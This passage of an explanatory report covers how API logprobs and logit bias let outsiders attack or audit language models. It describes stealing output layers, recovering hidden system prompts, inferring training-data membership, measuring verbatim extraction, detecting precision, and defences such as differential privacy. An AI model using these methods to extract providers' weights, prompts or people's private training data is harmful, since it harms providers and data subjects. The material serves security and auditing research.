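OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers extracted the output layers of ada and babbage for $16 in total, and the results were nearly identical to the real weights after adjusting for the unknown matrix. The paper's text describes the layer attack as successful on all five models, but its table lists the attack as not implemented on the other three, to protect their weights. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 applies only to the instruct model. The chat model would have cost about four times as much.

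Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. But the width is a clue to a model's size, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it for the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate for a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values of its outputs dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and corrupted outputs would make a model look wider than it is. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo did too.

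Only the upper limit of about 4,650 comes from measurement. The parameter count is much less certain, because a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have far more parameters than other models of the same width.

### Why logit bias was necessary

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens in a vocabulary of about 100,000, which would not have been enough on their own to recover the output layer. But users could apply a logit bias to bring any token into the top five, so an attacker could collect the missing values over many queries.

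Hiding the logprobs would not have stopped the attack. A user who sees only which token the model picks can still find how much bias another token needs to become the first choice, and that bias reveals how far the token's logit is below the top one. The team's best method without logprobs took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 with them, and was slightly less precise. The researchers estimated that having both logprobs and logit bias cut the attack's cost by a factor of ten. Finlayson and colleagues, whose method without logprobs was less efficient, estimated that mapping the subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $16,384 without logprobs and about $500 with them.

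Neither team had an attack that worked without logit bias. Anthropic did not offer the setting, so its models were not vulnerable to these attacks. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits.

Logit bias reveals more than either team realised. In exact arithmetic, a user can learn the logits only up to the shared constant. But computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the size of the number. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that this rounding reveals the constant too, even when the API returns only text. They used the leak to recover the output layer of a small model, again up to an unknown square matrix. Providers can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the user's bias. In the paper's tests, this did not change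 which tokens the model chose.

### Disclosure and the 2024 restrictions

According to the Carlini team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They built a working version in November and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. The team deleted all the data from its attacks on OpenAI's models.

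Both companies limited the use of logit bias and logprobs together. At OpenAI, a bias still changed what the model wrote, but the API now returned the logprobs without the bias applied. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one developer wanted to remove some tokens from the list of alternatives and sample from the rest. Another reported that this no longer worked as of 4 March, but that the API could now list 20 tokens instead of five.

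This restriction made the attack much more expensive but barely affected the overseers' methods in the earlier sections, because neither hallucination detectors based on average logprobs nor the logprob tracking of Chauvin and colleagues needs logit bias. OpenAI's later decision to stop returning logprobs from its strongest models impaired both methods far more.

An earlier change also hurt overseers more. In 2023 OpenAI stopped letting users combine logprobs with an "echo" option, which returned the logprob of every token in a text the user supplied. An auditor needs those logprobs to measure the probability of a rare harmful answer in a single pass.

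Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, each with its own cost.

| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Users can no longer constrain the output or imitate fine-tuning |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Users can ban words but not make them more or less likely |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Users can't see the probabilities that a bias produces |
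| Add noise to the logits | The model may become less useful |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | The provider has to keep a shared record of all users' requests |
| Change the last layer | More computation, and possibly a new model |

Two of these defences would also hinder auditors. Noise would make small changes to a model harder to detect, so logprob tracking would need more requests. One version of the last defence adds fake dimensions filled with random numbers, and the researchers used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. Both attackers and auditors who measured the width would get the wrong answer.

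### The subspace as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues regarded the leak as more of a benefit than a flaw. In the toy model, all outputs lie in one plane, and a second model with a different output layer would have a different plane. Two planes chosen at random in a five-dimensional space meet only at a single point. An output in the first model's plane therefore almost certainly did not come from the second model, so the plane works as a signature.

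The researchers found the same result with a real model. They took one output from Pythia-70M, a small open model with many published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The output fit the signature of the checkpoint that produced it, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after.

An auditor could use this to work out what a provider had changed. If the logits change but the subspace does not, the output layer is the same, so the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the provider has changed the output layer, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The researchers also speculate that a LoRA update would leave a recognisable trace. Logprob tracking can't make these distinctions. After the Grok incident in July 2025, a signature could have helped outsiders check xAI's claim that a change of instructions was the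 cause, if the bot on X had returned enough probabilities.

The signature could also expose a company that sold access to a stolen model, or to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match is stronger evidence than a mismatch, because a dishonest company could fine-tune the model slightly, which would change its signature.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs. They argued that a competitor can't build a better model from knowing the width of an existing one. The worst consequence they found was that full probability distributions became about 25 times cheaper to collect from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would help anyone trying to copy its capabilities. They thought the gain in trust between providers and customers outweighed this risk.

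They were probably right that the leak did little harm, since Carlini and colleagues could not identify any immediate harm from it. The benefit to auditors was also modest. Even after mapping the subspace, an auditor would need 1,000 to 32,000 API calls for each full output, while logprob tracking can detect a change with a few one-token requests. The signature is therefore better suited to investigating a change that a cheaper monitor has already found.

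### Signatures that are harder to forge

This kind of signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has mapped a model's subspace can invent logprobs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stronger one. Almost all modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the output layer. If the toy model did so, its hidden vectors would all lie on a circle, and W would stretch the circle into an ellipse within the plane. A forger who knew only the plane could invent points on it, but nearly all would miss the ellipse.

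Finding the ellipse takes many more outputs than finding the plane. For a model of width d, d outputs are enough to map the subspace, but fixing the ellipse takes about

d(d + 3)/2

outputs. In the toy model these numbers are 2 and 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an assumed width of 4,650, the second is about 10.8 million, and at OpenAI's prices in September 2025 the outputs would have cost over $150,000. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, the bill would be more than $16 million. The forger would then have to calculate the ellipse. The researchers extrapolated from small cases that this would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 processors, though they warn against taking the figure literally.

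Anyone who already knows a model's ellipse can check an output with little computation. In tests with four open models, the model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The researchers imagine a law that makes providers share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could determine who was right from the logprobs, without the prompt or the rest of the model.

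A forger could fool the check by saving real outputs and splicing them into an answer the model never gave. A more basic problem is that the check needs logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model's width. Ordinary users get at most 20, so the user in this story could not have given the third party enough to run the check.

An even stronger signature uses only the order in which the model ranks the tokens, not their probabilities. Five tokens have 120 possible orders, but the toy model can produce only 20 of them, whatever the prompt. A real model can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) tested 100 full rankings from a Pythia-70M checkpoint and found that after one more training step, the model could no longer produce any of them.

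The paper proves that building an output layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This is a weaker guarantee than cryptographers aim for, because the proof concerns the hardest cases and nobody knows how hard a typical one is. Still, if someone published what they said were the weights of a closed model, a few long rankings from the official API could show whether they were real.

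Full rankings also leak an approximate copy of the output layer, although the copy is far too rough to forge the signature. This weakens the 2024 defence of replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. The change would stop the original attack, but a user who can ban tokens can work out the order in which the model ranks them, and could use that to recover the rougher copy.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that providers publish only the top of the ranking. For Pythia-70M, a list of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens would identify the model without revealing its output layer. For larger models, they suggest listing as many tokens as the model's width, which is 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3. This is the clearest example so far of a report designed to help overseers and not attackers, but no API in the surveys described earlier returns more than 20 tokens. Any change to the output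 layer also changes the signature completely, so overseers can't use it to tell whether an update was large or trivial.

### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

Logprobs can also reveal a model's precision, which is the number of bits used to store each of its numbers. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but may worsen its answers, and companies rarely disclose what they use. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026) that a single API call can be enough to find out.

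Suppose a model rounds every logit to a multiple of 0.25, and its only three tokens have logits of 2, 1.25 and 0.5. Converting these to logprobs subtracts the same constant, about 2.528, from each one. The results, about -0.528, -1.278 and -2.028, don't look rounded, but adding the constant back returns all three to multiples of 0.25. If the model had stored its logits more finely, probably no constant would make all three multiples of 0.25.

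In actual number formats, the grid gets coarser as the numbers get larger, but the same idea works. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer can check every possible constant in milliseconds. With 20 logprobs, a false match is very unlikely. The team's write-up, *precision extraction*, puts the chance that 20 BF16 logits would also fit an 8-bit grid at about 1 in 10³⁰.

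On 100 prompts per model, the method indicated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Two Gemini 2.0 models also appeared to use 32-bit logits. The result for each model was the same on at least 97 of the 100 prompts, but the researchers could not confirm the results with the companies. The method sometimes confuses the two 8-bit formats it covers. It also measures only the logits, and a provider may store the rest of the model in a different format.

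The researchers think an attacker gains little from this information. An auditor gains more, because switching to lower precision is one way a provider could quietly cut costs. Logprob tracking might detect such a switch, and this method could then identify it. The method doesn't need logit bias, so the 2024 restrictions didn't affect it, but it can't work on a model that returns no logprobs. Adding a little random noise would also defeat it.

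### Recovering hidden prompts

The hidden instructions in a product's system prompt affect the probability of every token in the reply. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that these probabilities can reveal the hidden text.

Their first experiment replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and looked at the model's probabilities for a token much later in the text. The probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens differed slightly. So the full distribution contains information about earlier words that no longer have much effect on what the model writes next.

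The researchers then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from these traces. They ran 2.33 million prompts through the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained the inverter on the resulting next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of new prompts of the same kind exactly, and 23% when the prompts were run through the chat version of Llama 2.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this with the geometry described above. In the toy model, anyone who has mapped the plane needs only two logits to calculate the other three. Likewise, about 4,600 logprobs contain all the information in GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277, if its width is near the estimate. An inverter can therefore read the distributions for about 21 tokens of a reply using no more logprobs than one full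 distribution contains. The extra tokens help because a model often repeats or paraphrases part of its prompt later in the reply.

The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama 2. The text-only inverter is output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024. The inverters were trained on general prompts but not on the other two sets.

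| Method | What it reads | General prompts | Coding prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reveal its prompt | Text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| output2prompt | Text | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities of one token | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities of 64 tokens | 51% | 60% | 13% |

Reading only one token's probabilities was hardly better than reading text, and it was worse on coding prompts. Reading probabilities over many tokens produced the large gain. On models with no chat training, asking the model for its prompt also works better than the table indicates. The best of 20 hand-written requests recovered 36.5% of the general prompts from the base version of Llama 2, more than Morris and colleagues' inverter did.

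These models are all old, and newer ones may be harder to invert. With 32 tokens, Nazir and colleagues recovered 33% of general prompts from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. They think its more thorough post-training explains the lower rate.

### How much this threatens real system prompts

Real system prompts proved much harder to recover than the test prompts. Nazir and colleagues tried their inverter on two public collections of system prompts and measured success with token F1, a score for how many words the guess and the true prompt share. The inverter scored 89% on general prompts to the chat version of Llama 2, but only 38% and 34% on the two collections. The text-only method scored 25% and 32% on the same model, so the logprobs added almost nothing for the second collection. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the inverter's scores to 51% and 44%, still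 far from an exact copy.

An attacker would also need an inverter trained for the target model. When the researchers applied their Llama inverter to general prompts for Mistral 7B, it scored 38%, while the text-only method scored 61%. Training a new inverter for a closed model would be extremely expensive, because the training set would need about 147 billion logprobs (2 million prompts, 16 tokens of each reply and 4,600 logprobs per token). The text-only method needs no logprobs, so it is the more realistic threat to most commercial products.

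Logit bias matters here too. Morris and colleagues showed that a user with logit bias can reconstruct the full probabilities even from an API that returns only text, though it takes many queries. Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing logit bias would block their attack, but they advise companies not to rely on the attack's cost or on post-training to protect a sensitive prompt. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that leaked prompts should do little damage, because companies already know that system prompts leak and should not put secrets in them.

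### Checking an undisclosed system prompt

Overseers also have reasons to recover a system prompt. After the Grok incidents, for example, they had no proof that the bot was using the prompts xAI had promised to publish. An inverter could in principle provide some evidence of whether it was.

In practice, its guesses would make poor evidence. A reconstruction that scores 38% might show that a prompt mentions a particular politician, but not whether it tells the model to criticise or defend them. Because an inverter is a language model, it can also produce a fluent prompt that the company never wrote. An auditor should treat its output as a lead and look for confirmation, for example by testing the product with questions whose answers the suspected instruction would affect.

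Checking whether a product uses its published prompt should be easier than recovering an unknown prompt. An auditor could send the published text and a short question to the same model through the developer's API, ask the product the same question, and compare the logprobs of the first token. If they differed by more than the usual noise, the prompt or something else about the service would be different. This test would need only the ordinary top-20 list of logprobs, without logit bias, so a provider could allow it without reopening the attack on its output layer. But the product would also have to return logprobs. Consumer chatbots generally return only text, so the auditor would have to compare many answers instead and could easily miss a small edit to the prompt.

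## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Training raises the probability a model assigns to each text it reads, so a model that is unusually confident about a text may have trained on it. Testing whether it did is called membership inference, and it can reveal private medical information. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model associated with a certain disease. Someone who learns that a person's clinical record was in the training data also learns that the person probably has the disease.

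A publisher can use the same test to find out that a company trained on its book. An overseer can use it to find out that a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark, which would make its score nearly worthless. Zhao and colleagues add that it can help check whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model. All these people compute the same number, so a provider can't give it to the publisher and withhold it from the person looking for patients.

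### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, which is the mean logprob with its sign reversed. Early attacks, as described in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), applied one cut-off to every text and classified any text with a lower loss as training data. But some texts are easier to predict than others. A nursery rhyme might have a loss of about 1 on any model, whether or not that copy was in the training data. A doctor's note full of abbreviations might have a loss of 4 on models trained without it and 3 on models trained with it. With a cut-off of 2, the test would classify the rhyme as training data and the note as not, regardless of which texts the model was trained on.

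Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each text against its own history. (Nicholas Carlini also led the 2024 attack on OpenAI's output layers.) In their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the text and some without it, and records each one's loss on the text. Fitting a bell curve to each group gives a ratio:

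Λ = p(loss | text in training data) / p(loss | text not in training data)

Suppose the losses on the doctor's note average 3.0 for reference models trained on it and 4.0 for those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 3.2, the ratio is about 28, which is good evidence that the model trained on the note. For the rhyme, the averages might be 0.95 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 0.97 then gives a ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

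*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes black-box attacks, which use only this loss, as nearly as effective as white-box attacks, which have access to the model's weights, because the loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. The paper also reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Developers can calculate this ratio as a warning sign without running an attack.

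### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers score these tests. Papers used to report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a test can identify any member with confidence. For example, a broad test might flag 60% of members and 50% of non-members, while a narrow test flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, both tests have an average accuracy of about 55%.

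In practice, usually only a small share of the texts tested were in the training data. The table shows what happens when someone runs both tests on 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 were in the training data.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 600 | 49,500 | 1.2% |
| Narrow test | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Neither a blackmailer nor a court could use the broad test, but the narrow test exposes 100 people, and anyone it flags has a 50% chance of having been in the data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate, the share of members that a test flags, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and LiRA's true-positive rate was ten times higher.

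Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though, half of the narrow test's flags are wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Their method compares each candidate with a set of known non-members. If none of 999 non-members looks as much like training data as the candidate does, the candidate gets a p-value of 1/1,000. Among 99,000 non-member candidates, about 99 would get a p-value that low by chance, so the method adjusts the p-values for the number of candidates and for their shared comparison set. Zhao and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, but a publisher checking thousands of titles would need the same kind of correction.

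### Results on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute because it needs reference models, and for years nobody had tried it on language models at a realistic scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. In the main experiment, each model was trained on its data once, with 20 training tokens per parameter, and each attack used 128 reference models. Doubling the number of reference models improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

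The attack worked only weakly. The AUROC peaked at 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters, fell to 0.547 at 489 million and was 0.553 for the largest. The researchers had expected similar results at every size, and they suggest several possible reasons for the differences, such as small variations between training runs. The pattern is too irregular to extrapolate safely to models hundreds of times larger.

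Repetition made training texts clearly easier to detect. When a model with 44 million parameters was trained twice on half of its data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts used late in training also tended to be easier to detect. The effect of repetition probably favours auditors in one respect, because a popular book or a well-known benchmark may appear on hundreds of websites, while a patient's record may appear once. But if a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records, repeating each several times at the very end of training, its patients face close to the highest risk of detection.

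Few outsiders could run LiRA on a commercial model, since they would need to know roughly how the company trained it and then train dozens of similar models for reference. Other tests need less computation because they don't use reference models. Some compare the model's loss on the text with the text's size after ordinary compression, and others compare it with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. According to Hayes and colleagues, such tests often barely beat guessing under controlled conditions.

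### The objection about dates

Several papers had reported much better results for these low-compute tests, with AUROCs of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that other researchers no longer trust those figures because of how the papers chose their unseen texts. The papers used texts written after a model's training data ended, to be certain that the model had not seen them. Older and newer texts differ in many ways, so a program that never queried the model could score well by looking for recent dates, names or topics. A test based on the model's loss may be picking up the same differences.

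If a model has a lower loss on a publisher's novels from last decade than on this year's, it may have trained on the older novels, or it may be better at predicting older prose in general. A fair comparison needs texts that differ from the suspect one by chance alone. For example, an author could write 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random to publish in a book, and keep the rest secret. If a model hasn't trained on the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will give that sentence the highest probability of the 1,000. This test only works for books that haven't been published yet.

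An auditor can check after the fact whether a model was trained on a benchmark. Oren and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the order of a benchmark's questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not tend to give the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. The auditor can compare the probability of the published order with the probabilities of many shuffled orders, much like the permutation test for API changes. The test needs the logprobs of the whole file, and it would miss a model that had seen the questions in some other order.

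### The risk that a model reproduces a text

Copyright holders often care more about whether a model will reproduce a book for other people than about whether it was trained on the book. For an exact copy, this risk is as easy to calculate as the probability of any other fixed output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA the start of a passage and sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. The probability that it would continue with the exact text was 0.1431, or about one in seven. For a 50-token continuation, that requires an average probability of 0.96 per token.

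The usual test always picks the most likely next token and checks whether the result matches the original. Here that gave a slightly different continuation, with a probability of 0.1477, so the test would have missed this and recorded no extraction.

That continuation was still a near copy, and so was a third, which had a probability of 0.0671. The three have a combined probability of 0.358. With a vocabulary of 32,000, changing at most two of 50 tokens gives more than a trillion near copies, far too many to score one by one. Sampling is an alternative, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a risk of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

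Their solution adapts beam search. The program extends partial continuations one token at a time, keeping the 20 most likely at each step, until it reaches the end of the passage. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The true risk can't be lower than this total, because any near copies the search missed would only add to it. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On another *Gatsby* passage, the total was 89% of the risk estimated from 10,000 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the search raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

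Liu and colleagues calculate a more pessimistic figure by assuming that the attacker also controls the decoding settings. Suppose the next token of a protected text has a probability of only 0.05 but ranks second. An attacker who restricts the model to its top two tokens and sets a very high temperature can make that token appear nearly half the time. In general, a token of rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, so the limit for a whole passage is the product of these fractions. Real attackers would succeed less often because they don't know the rank of the right token in advance.

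Extraction and membership are different risks, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between them. A model can easily recite the rhyme, for example, but this doesn't show which copy it read. LiRA gives strong evidence that the model read the doctor's note, but with a loss of 3.2 per token, the chance of the model producing 50 tokens of the note is less than 1 in 10⁶⁹. An overseer who tests only for membership could therefore approve a model that recites copyrighted books. Reciting a text also doesn't prove that the model trained on it. Liu and colleagues found that some passages from outside the training data were easy to extract, and that boilerplate such as form emails was especially easy to reproduce.

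### What 20 logprobs add to text alone

Since OpenAI removed the "echo" option, its customers can't request the logprobs of a text they supply. They can still recover these logprobs where an API returns the top 20 for each next token and will continue a given text. For a 200-token passage, the user sends 200 requests, each containing a little more of the passage, and looks up the actual next token in each list. This uses about 20,000 input tokens, which cost 4 cents at $2 per million. A user who sees only text would have to sample repeatedly at every position, which takes 320,000 samples at the 1,600 per position used in the earlier example.

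If the real token isn't among the 20 listed, the user learns only an upper limit on its probability. This is a problem for Min-K%, a membership test that averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, on the theory that a text the model hasn't seen will contain a few very unlikely ones. Those tokens are the most likely to be missing from the list. But if a rare surname does make the list after the words "the patient," that suggests the text may have been in the training data.

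Logprobs reduce the number of queries just as much when testing for extraction. An auditor can measure a 0.001 risk of an exact 50-token copy with 50 requests instead of about 100,000 samples, as long as every token appears in the returned list of logprobs. An attacker who only wants the text has less use for logprobs, because a passage with a probability of 0.14 will appear after about seven samples on average. But logprobs help an attacker who doesn't know the original to distinguish memorised text from invented text, and Liu and colleagues note that extraction attacks have used membership tests for this.

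Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of listed probabilities as one defence. In their tests, 20% of book passages could be extracted within 2³² expected queries (over four billion) per passage. Extra training against reciting text cut that share to 0.4%, and API limits cut it further to 0.03%. Few real attackers could make anywhere near that many queries, so these figures describe a worst case.

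Without logprobs from OpenAI's strongest models, outside auditors can look for passages that these models recite often, but they can't measure the likelihood of rarer recitations at a reasonable cost.

### Hiding the confidence scores

If confidence scores reveal which examples were in the training data, one defence is to hide or blur the scores. MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019 for classifiers, adds a small amount of carefully chosen noise to them. The noise is meant to fool the classifier that an attacker would use to separate members of the training data from non-members. It never changes the top answer, so users still get the same diagnosis or label.

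Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that attackers need only the model's label, not its confidence scores. Their attacks test how often the label stays the same when the input is altered. Suppose an attacker makes 100 altered copies of an X-ray by shifting it or adding noise. If the model was trained on the original, it might give 97 of the copies the same label, compared with 81 for a similar X-ray that wasn't in its training data. The attacker can use this count in place of the hidden confidence score, and MemGuard can't alter the count without changing the labels. The label-only attacks did about as well as those that used confidence scores, and they broke several defences of this type.

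Masking confidence scores forces an attacker to make many queries instead of one, but this would mainly slow a patient attacker down. It also harms honest users immediately, because the scores they see are no longer the model's own. A doctor who relies on calibrated confidence, for example, would be worse off.

Changing the model is a better defence than changing what it reports. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, explain that overconfident models leak more because they give especially high confidence to their training examples. Better calibration can therefore both help overseers and hinder attackers, which is unusual for measures in this field. It isn't a complete defence, because equally well-calibrated models can leak different amounts. For example, a model of a very unpredictable subject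 spreads its confidence more evenly, which makes its training examples harder to identify.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found only two defences that stopped all their attacks: differential privacy and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an algorithm releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

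P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To apply this to membership, let S be the set of results that would make an attacker say "member". The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. This limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. Cresswell (2025) stresses this advantage in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, because the failure of a known attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail.

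The usual way to train a model under this guarantee is to cap each example's influence on every update and then add random noise. Both steps reduce accuracy. Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, report that accuracy fell from 77% to 60% on a standard set of small photographs and from 70% to 64% on chest X-rays. Even with these losses, ε was 8, which makes e^ε nearly 3,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that guarantee would allow a test to catch more than 99.9% of members. Known attacks may catch far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

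Nor does the guarantee prevent a model from reciting text. It limits the change that one record makes, so it does little about text that the model would be likely to produce anyway. Liu and colleagues use a known bound on the chance of producing a text:

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε - 1 + 1/p₀)

p₀ is the chance that the model produces the text without having trained on it. If p₀ is 0.5 and the privacy parameter ε is 1, the model may still produce the text 73% of the time. In experiments, training with differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε further helped only to a limited extent.

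Differential privacy protects a copied book in the same way as a patient's record, so it would also defeat a publisher's membership test. But the protection weakens as a text is repeated. If a text appears in 50 separate records, the ε for the whole text is 50 times as large, which in practice leaves no guarantee. A benchmark copied by many websites would therefore remain detectable in a model that hid a single medical record. Patients with 50 records each would also lose their protection, unless the developer treated all of one person's records as a unit.

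### Prediction sets and the cost of making them private

The length of a prediction set can give an attacker information about the training data, even though the set contains only answers and no confidence scores. Suppose a model lists every diagnosis to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.1. For a patient in its training data, the probabilities might be 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, so the set has one diagnosis. For a similar patient outside the data, they might be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the set has two. An attacker who knows the true diagnosis can treat a short, correct set as a sign that the patient was in the training data.

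Zhu and colleagues compare attacks that use the prediction set, the full list of probabilities, and the probability of the true answer alone, and they rank the prediction set as the least informative. Cresswell cites the same paper as evidence that prediction sets make attacks more successful. The two descriptions are compatible if Cresswell is comparing prediction sets with an answer alone, because a set gives an attacker more information than the answer but less than the probabilities.

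Prediction sets also put at risk the people whose data the builder uses to set the cut-off. This data consists of examples with known answers, which in a hospital are additional patient records. Training the model privately doesn't protect these patients, because their records are used only after training. The builder therefore also has to choose the cut-off privately, by adding noise to it. The noise could push coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, below its target, so a cautious builder loosens the cut-off enough to prevent this.

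*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the target by 2/(nε), where n is the number of calibration examples, so smaller datasets need larger adjustments. If the target is 90% and ε is 0.1, 1,000 examples raise it to 92%. With 200 examples it rises to 100%, so the set would have to include every possible answer. The paper reduces this problem by using all the data for both training and calibration instead of splitting it, though its proof that the sets reach the target depends on two additional assumptions.

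Romanus and Molinari measured the drawback on simulated data with two possible answers, 2,400 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%. They compared their method with one that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022. Each cell gives the coverage and the average number of answers in a set.

| Privacy budget for the cut-off | Angelopoulos and colleagues | Romanus and Molinari |
|---|---|---|
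| 0.1 | 100%, 2.00 answers | 90.0%, 1.40 answers |
| 1 | 92.2%, 1.48 answers | 90.0%, 1.40 answers |
| 10 | 90.2%, 1.41 answers | 90.0%, 1.40 answers |

At the strictest budget, the older method almost always listed both answers, which is no use to the user. The comparison is skewed in favor of the newer method and makes it seem to provide privacy with no loss of usefulness. Romanus and Molinari measure their own budget on a different scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy, and treat 0.1 on that scale as equivalent to ε = 0.1. By their paper's own conversion formula, it corresponds to an ε of about 2.2 when δ is 1 in 100,000. The older method did reasonably well around that level, averaging 1.46 answers at ε = 1.5 and 1.43 at ε = 3.

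The newer method also lacks the firm guarantee of coverage. With only 24 calibration examples, its sets contained the right answer 85% of the time instead of 90%. The older method reached 98% in the same test, but only because it listed both answers in nearly every case.

Training the model privately worsened the results more than choosing the cut-off privately did. In the same simulation, it reduced the model's accuracy from 83% to 75% and lengthened the newer method's sets from 1.18 answers to 1.40. Cresswell adds that capping each example's influence also worsens calibration, which lengthens the sets further. An overseer can normally take a longer set as a sign that the question is hard, but here some of the extra length comes from the privacy protection, and the overseer can't tell how much.

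## Distillation and the extraction campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that guarding a model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never needs them. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, so the dispute is about who distils whose model, not about the technique itself.

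### What probabilities add to an answer

Suppose a teacher model classifies a photograph of a husky and assigns a probability of 0.90 to dog, 0.09 to wolf and 0.01 to truck. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that a husky looks much more like a wolf than like a truck, which will help it with other photographs of both animals. The answer "dog" alone would give the student no information about how the two wrong answers differ.

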